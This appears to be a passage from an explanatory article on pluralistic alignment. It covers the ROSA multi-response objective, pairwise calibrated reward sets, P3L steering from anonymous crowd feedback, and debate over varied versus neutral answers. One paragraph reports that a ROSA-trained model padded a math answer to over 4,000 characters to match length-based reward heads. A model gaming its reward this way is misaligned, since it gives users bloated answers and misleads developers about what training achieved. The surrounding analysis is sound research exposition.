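2. The trainer draws a reward head at random, using the weights as probabilities. (With only a few heads, it can use all of them and weight the results.)
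3. The whole set of responses gets the highest score that this head gives to any of them.
4. Each response gets credit for the amount by which the set's score would fall without it.

The objective is

max over π of E[Σ w_k max_i r_k(y_i)], where y_1, …, y_n are independent responses from π.

This is the ordinary blend when n = 1. With two or more responses, repeating an answer adds nothing to the set's score. The table shows the credit for pairs of responses in the running example, with both heads included.

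| Sampled pair | Credit |
|---|---|
| A and A | 0 for both |
| A and B | 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B |
| A and C | 0.33 for A, 0.18 for C |
| B and C | 0.22 for B, 0.27 for C |

Suppose the policy gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Group 1 finds its favorite in a pair unless both responses are B, and group 2 does unless both are A, so the objective is

0.6[1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.4[1 − p²].

The slope, 1.2(1 − p) − 0.8p, is zero at p = 0.6, so the best policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which is also the split that maximizes the per-policy Nash product. It scores 0.76, compared with 0.60 for always giving A and 0.45 for always giving C. Moving some probability to C would lower the score. If C were worth 0.55 to each group, the best policy would give A 55% of the time, B 35% and C 10%.

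GX-Chen and colleagues prove more general results for heads that each give 1 to a different favorite response and 0 to everything else. If m such heads have equal weights, the only optimal policy gives each favorite 1/m of the time, for any n of at least 2. If the weights differ, the policy serves the k heads with the largest weights and gives head i's favorite with probability

p_i = 1 − (k − 1) · w_i^(−1/(n−1)) / Σ_j w_j^(−1/(n−1)),

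where the sum covers those k heads, and k is as large as possible while keeping every p_i positive.

For two heads and n = 2, the probabilities equal the weights exactly. That doesn't hold in general, as the formula's results for three heads with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 show:

| Responses per set (n) | First head's favorite | Second head's favorite | Third head's favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
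| 3 | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| 4 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 8 | 41% | 35% | 24% |

The group with a weight of 10% gets nothing at n = 2 and more than twice its share at n = 8. A developer who wants proportional shares therefore has to choose n carefully or adjust the weights.

ROSA can favor a mix because, for heads of this kind, it is equivalent to a per-policy rule. A group whose average reward is v finds its favorite among n responses with probability 1 − (1 − v)^n, which is a nonlinear function of the average. Other per-policy rules are hard to train on because of sampling bias. ROSA avoids this bias because the trainer samples sets of n responses, the same size its objective is defined on.

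The researchers write that ROSA produces diversity without lowering expected reward. This is true if the favorites all have the same average reward, as they do when the weights are equal. In the running example, the 60/40 split lowers the average reward by 0.08.

### Opposed rewards, answer lengths and unreliable judges

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested ROSA on two exactly opposed rewards. A very small language model read three numbers and wrote five more. One reward head gave +1 if all the new numbers had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if none did, and 0 for a mixture. The other head gave the same scores with the signs reversed. The two rewards always cancel, so ordinary training did not improve the model. After training with ROSA, a single response met a given head's criterion about half the time, and larger samples contained both kinds of answer.

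They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on math problems, using four reward heads. Each head gave 1 to a correct answer within a certain range of lengths: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. Together the ranges cover nearly every answer, so the blend rewards all correct answers equally, but ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters. The model trained with ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate.

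This variety can come from padding. In one published example, a response from the ROSA model simplified 6(1 + 2i) − 3i in 196 characters. Another took 4,245, mostly by repeating the calculation and adding general remarks about the uses of complex numbers. The heads rewarded length, which the model could supply by padding its answer.

In the last experiment, eight judges scored answers to math problems, each giving a 1 to any answer that matched its own target. Either 6, 3 or 1 of the judges had the correct target, and the trainer had no information about which ones. ROSA was more robust to the judges with wrong targets than ordinary training and two pessimistic ensemble rules, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. It also did better on new problems from the AIME 2025 competition, measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

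The pessimistic rules struggled because they can fail to reward the right answer when some judges are wrong. If even one judge is wrong, every answer gets a 0 from at least one judge, so the minimum is always 0 and provides no training signal. With three correct judges, the right answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, and subtracting the second from the first gives a score of −0.11. An answer that no judge accepts scores 0, so training favors it over the right one.

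Pass@k also makes a policy that hedges look better than it is. Many attempts are useful in a search for a program or a proof, because a checker can pick out the one that works. Someone who sees a single answer and can't check it gains much less from a policy that spreads its replies across the answers that different reward models prefer.

### Reward models that vote like the population

ROSA needs a set of reward heads to start from. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* shows how to learn such a set from vote shares, without knowing who voted for what. A weighted set of reward functions is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that score the first response higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. The calibration error, ε, is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

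The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward function. For the Overton aim, the system can show answers from all the policies or merge the answers into one. For the steerable aim, it can let the user choose a policy. For the distributional aim, it can pick a policy at random according to the weights, which produces the mixture of the policies instead of their geometric mean.

A set of reward functions whose size is proportional to 1/ε is provably enough, however many people there are. The proof shows only that such a set exists. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP.

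Their practical method adds one reward model at a time. The first learns to predict the vote shares, and each later one learns to predict the existing set's remaining errors. After each addition, the algorithm recomputes all the weights. The researchers built sets of eight this way from Llama-3-8B, using four datasets in which several human or simulated annotators judged each pair.

On new prompts, two to four reward models were better calibrated than any single reward function could be, and the gains tapered off at around six. The comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because it treats a single function as predicting that everyone will prefer the same response. On a pair that splits people 60–40, such a function has a squared error of at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts probabilities and could get that pair exactly right, though the developer would still get only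 one policy from it.

To check that the reward models in each set differed, the researchers had them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings clearly differed, though less so for summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers didn't train the separate policies, so the experiment doesn't show how much those policies would differ.

Matching the votes on every pair also doesn't guarantee that each group's favorite is kept. In the running example, the two groups' own reward functions, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, are perfectly calibrated if people always choose the response they prefer. But Kim and colleagues' alternative population, in which 40% of people rank C first and nobody ranks B first, would cast the same votes, so a set that copies it is also perfectly calibrated. If each policy gave only its favorite, that set would produce A 60% of the time, C 40% of the time, and never B. The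 researchers acknowledge that pairwise votes can't settle such questions and suggest asking people to rank larger sets of responses.

### Steering from anonymous comparisons

Users may not know which of several policies suits them. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, infer it from a few comparisons. Their method, P3L, which they released in October 2026, can learn from training data that doesn't record who made each choice:

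1. A neural network turns each recorded behavior into a list of numbers.
2. For each comparison, the algorithm subtracts the list for the rejected behavior from the list for the chosen one.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds a few directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. Each direction and its opposite become reward heads.
4. A new user makes some comparisons, and the heads that predict them best get the largest weights.
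5. Reinforcement learning trains a policy for that user on the weighted average of the heads.

The last step is the familiar blend, but its weights come from one person, so other people's opposing preferences don't cancel that person's.

Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated driving and robot tasks, with simulated users who each cared about a single objective. The hardest tests involved a robot in a kitchen, where one user might want it to open the microwave and another to move the kettle. The table compares P3L with a single reward model shared by all users.

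| Number of possible tasks | Preferences predicted, single model | Preferences predicted, anonymous P3L | Task success, single model | Task success, anonymous P3L | Task success, P3L with annotator identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 27% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 53% | 83% | 18% | 24% | 80% |
| 4 | 55% | 72% | 0% | 5% | 66% |

With four tasks, the anonymous version predicted 72% of users' choices correctly, but the robot did what the user wanted only 5% of the time. A reward model can therefore predict preferences fairly well and still produce a policy that rarely satisfies them. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person helped considerably, which is another reason to store an anonymous ID for each annotator.

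### Who gains from a varied policy

One objection to random answers is that a person who asks once sees only one of them. If 60% of users want A, 40% want B, and the policy gives the two answers in those proportions, then 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of users get the answer they want, while always giving A would satisfy 60%. Two people could also ask the same question and get opposite advice.

Apart from fairness to group 2, another argument for a varied policy is that people often see more than one answer. If the system shows two independent responses, the 60/40 policy gives 76% of users the answer they want, compared with 60% for a policy that always gives A. A varied policy therefore suits brainstorming or choosing among drafts. It is a poor fit where a company needs tight control over the model's behavior, and Sorensen and colleagues give customer support as an example.

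Giving everyone C removes luck, but each group gets only 0.45. An answer that covers several views can also present a fringe position as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, but note that language models have struggled to express certainty accurately.

Another objection is that some views don't deserve a share of the replies. A policy that matches a population's views also reproduces its prejudices and factual mistakes. Sorensen and colleagues would limit the model to reasonable answers, meaning those supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence or by a significant part of the population. Developers could add restrictions for safety. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which answers to allow.

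*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a more mechanical test, which removes reward functions that disagree with too many people. The researchers prove limits on how much weight these outliers can have and on how much calibration suffers without them. With realistic numbers, the theorem guarantees little. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the best single reward function disagrees with a random person on 20% of pairs. The lowest threshold the theorem allows is then 70% disagreement, and it sets no useful limit on the total weight of functions above that threshold. Raising the threshold to 85% only limits the outliers' total weight to two-thirds. The test also measures unpopularity rather than harm, so it could remove a small religious group's views on medical care and keep a widespread prejudice.

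Steerable models can reinforce the views people already hold, so Halpern and colleagues, who proposed pairwise calibration, cite calls to limit personalization. They argue that a few shared policies are safer than one for each person, but on assisted dying, two policies are enough to separate readers completely. It might work better to limit what users can steer. They could freely choose the tone or level of detail, but a question about assisted dying would get C unless they asked for A or B. Halpern and colleagues also say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues, but that neutral wording can hide a biased framing.

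Refusing to personalize also has drawbacks. Sorensen and colleagues point out that many language models lean toward the views of wealthy, liberal Americans, and a model that no one can steer away from its default views is less useful to everybody else. They also warn that steering by group can reduce people to stereotypes. Kalra and colleagues ask users for a few comparisons of their own, which avoids guessing their views from their nationality or age.
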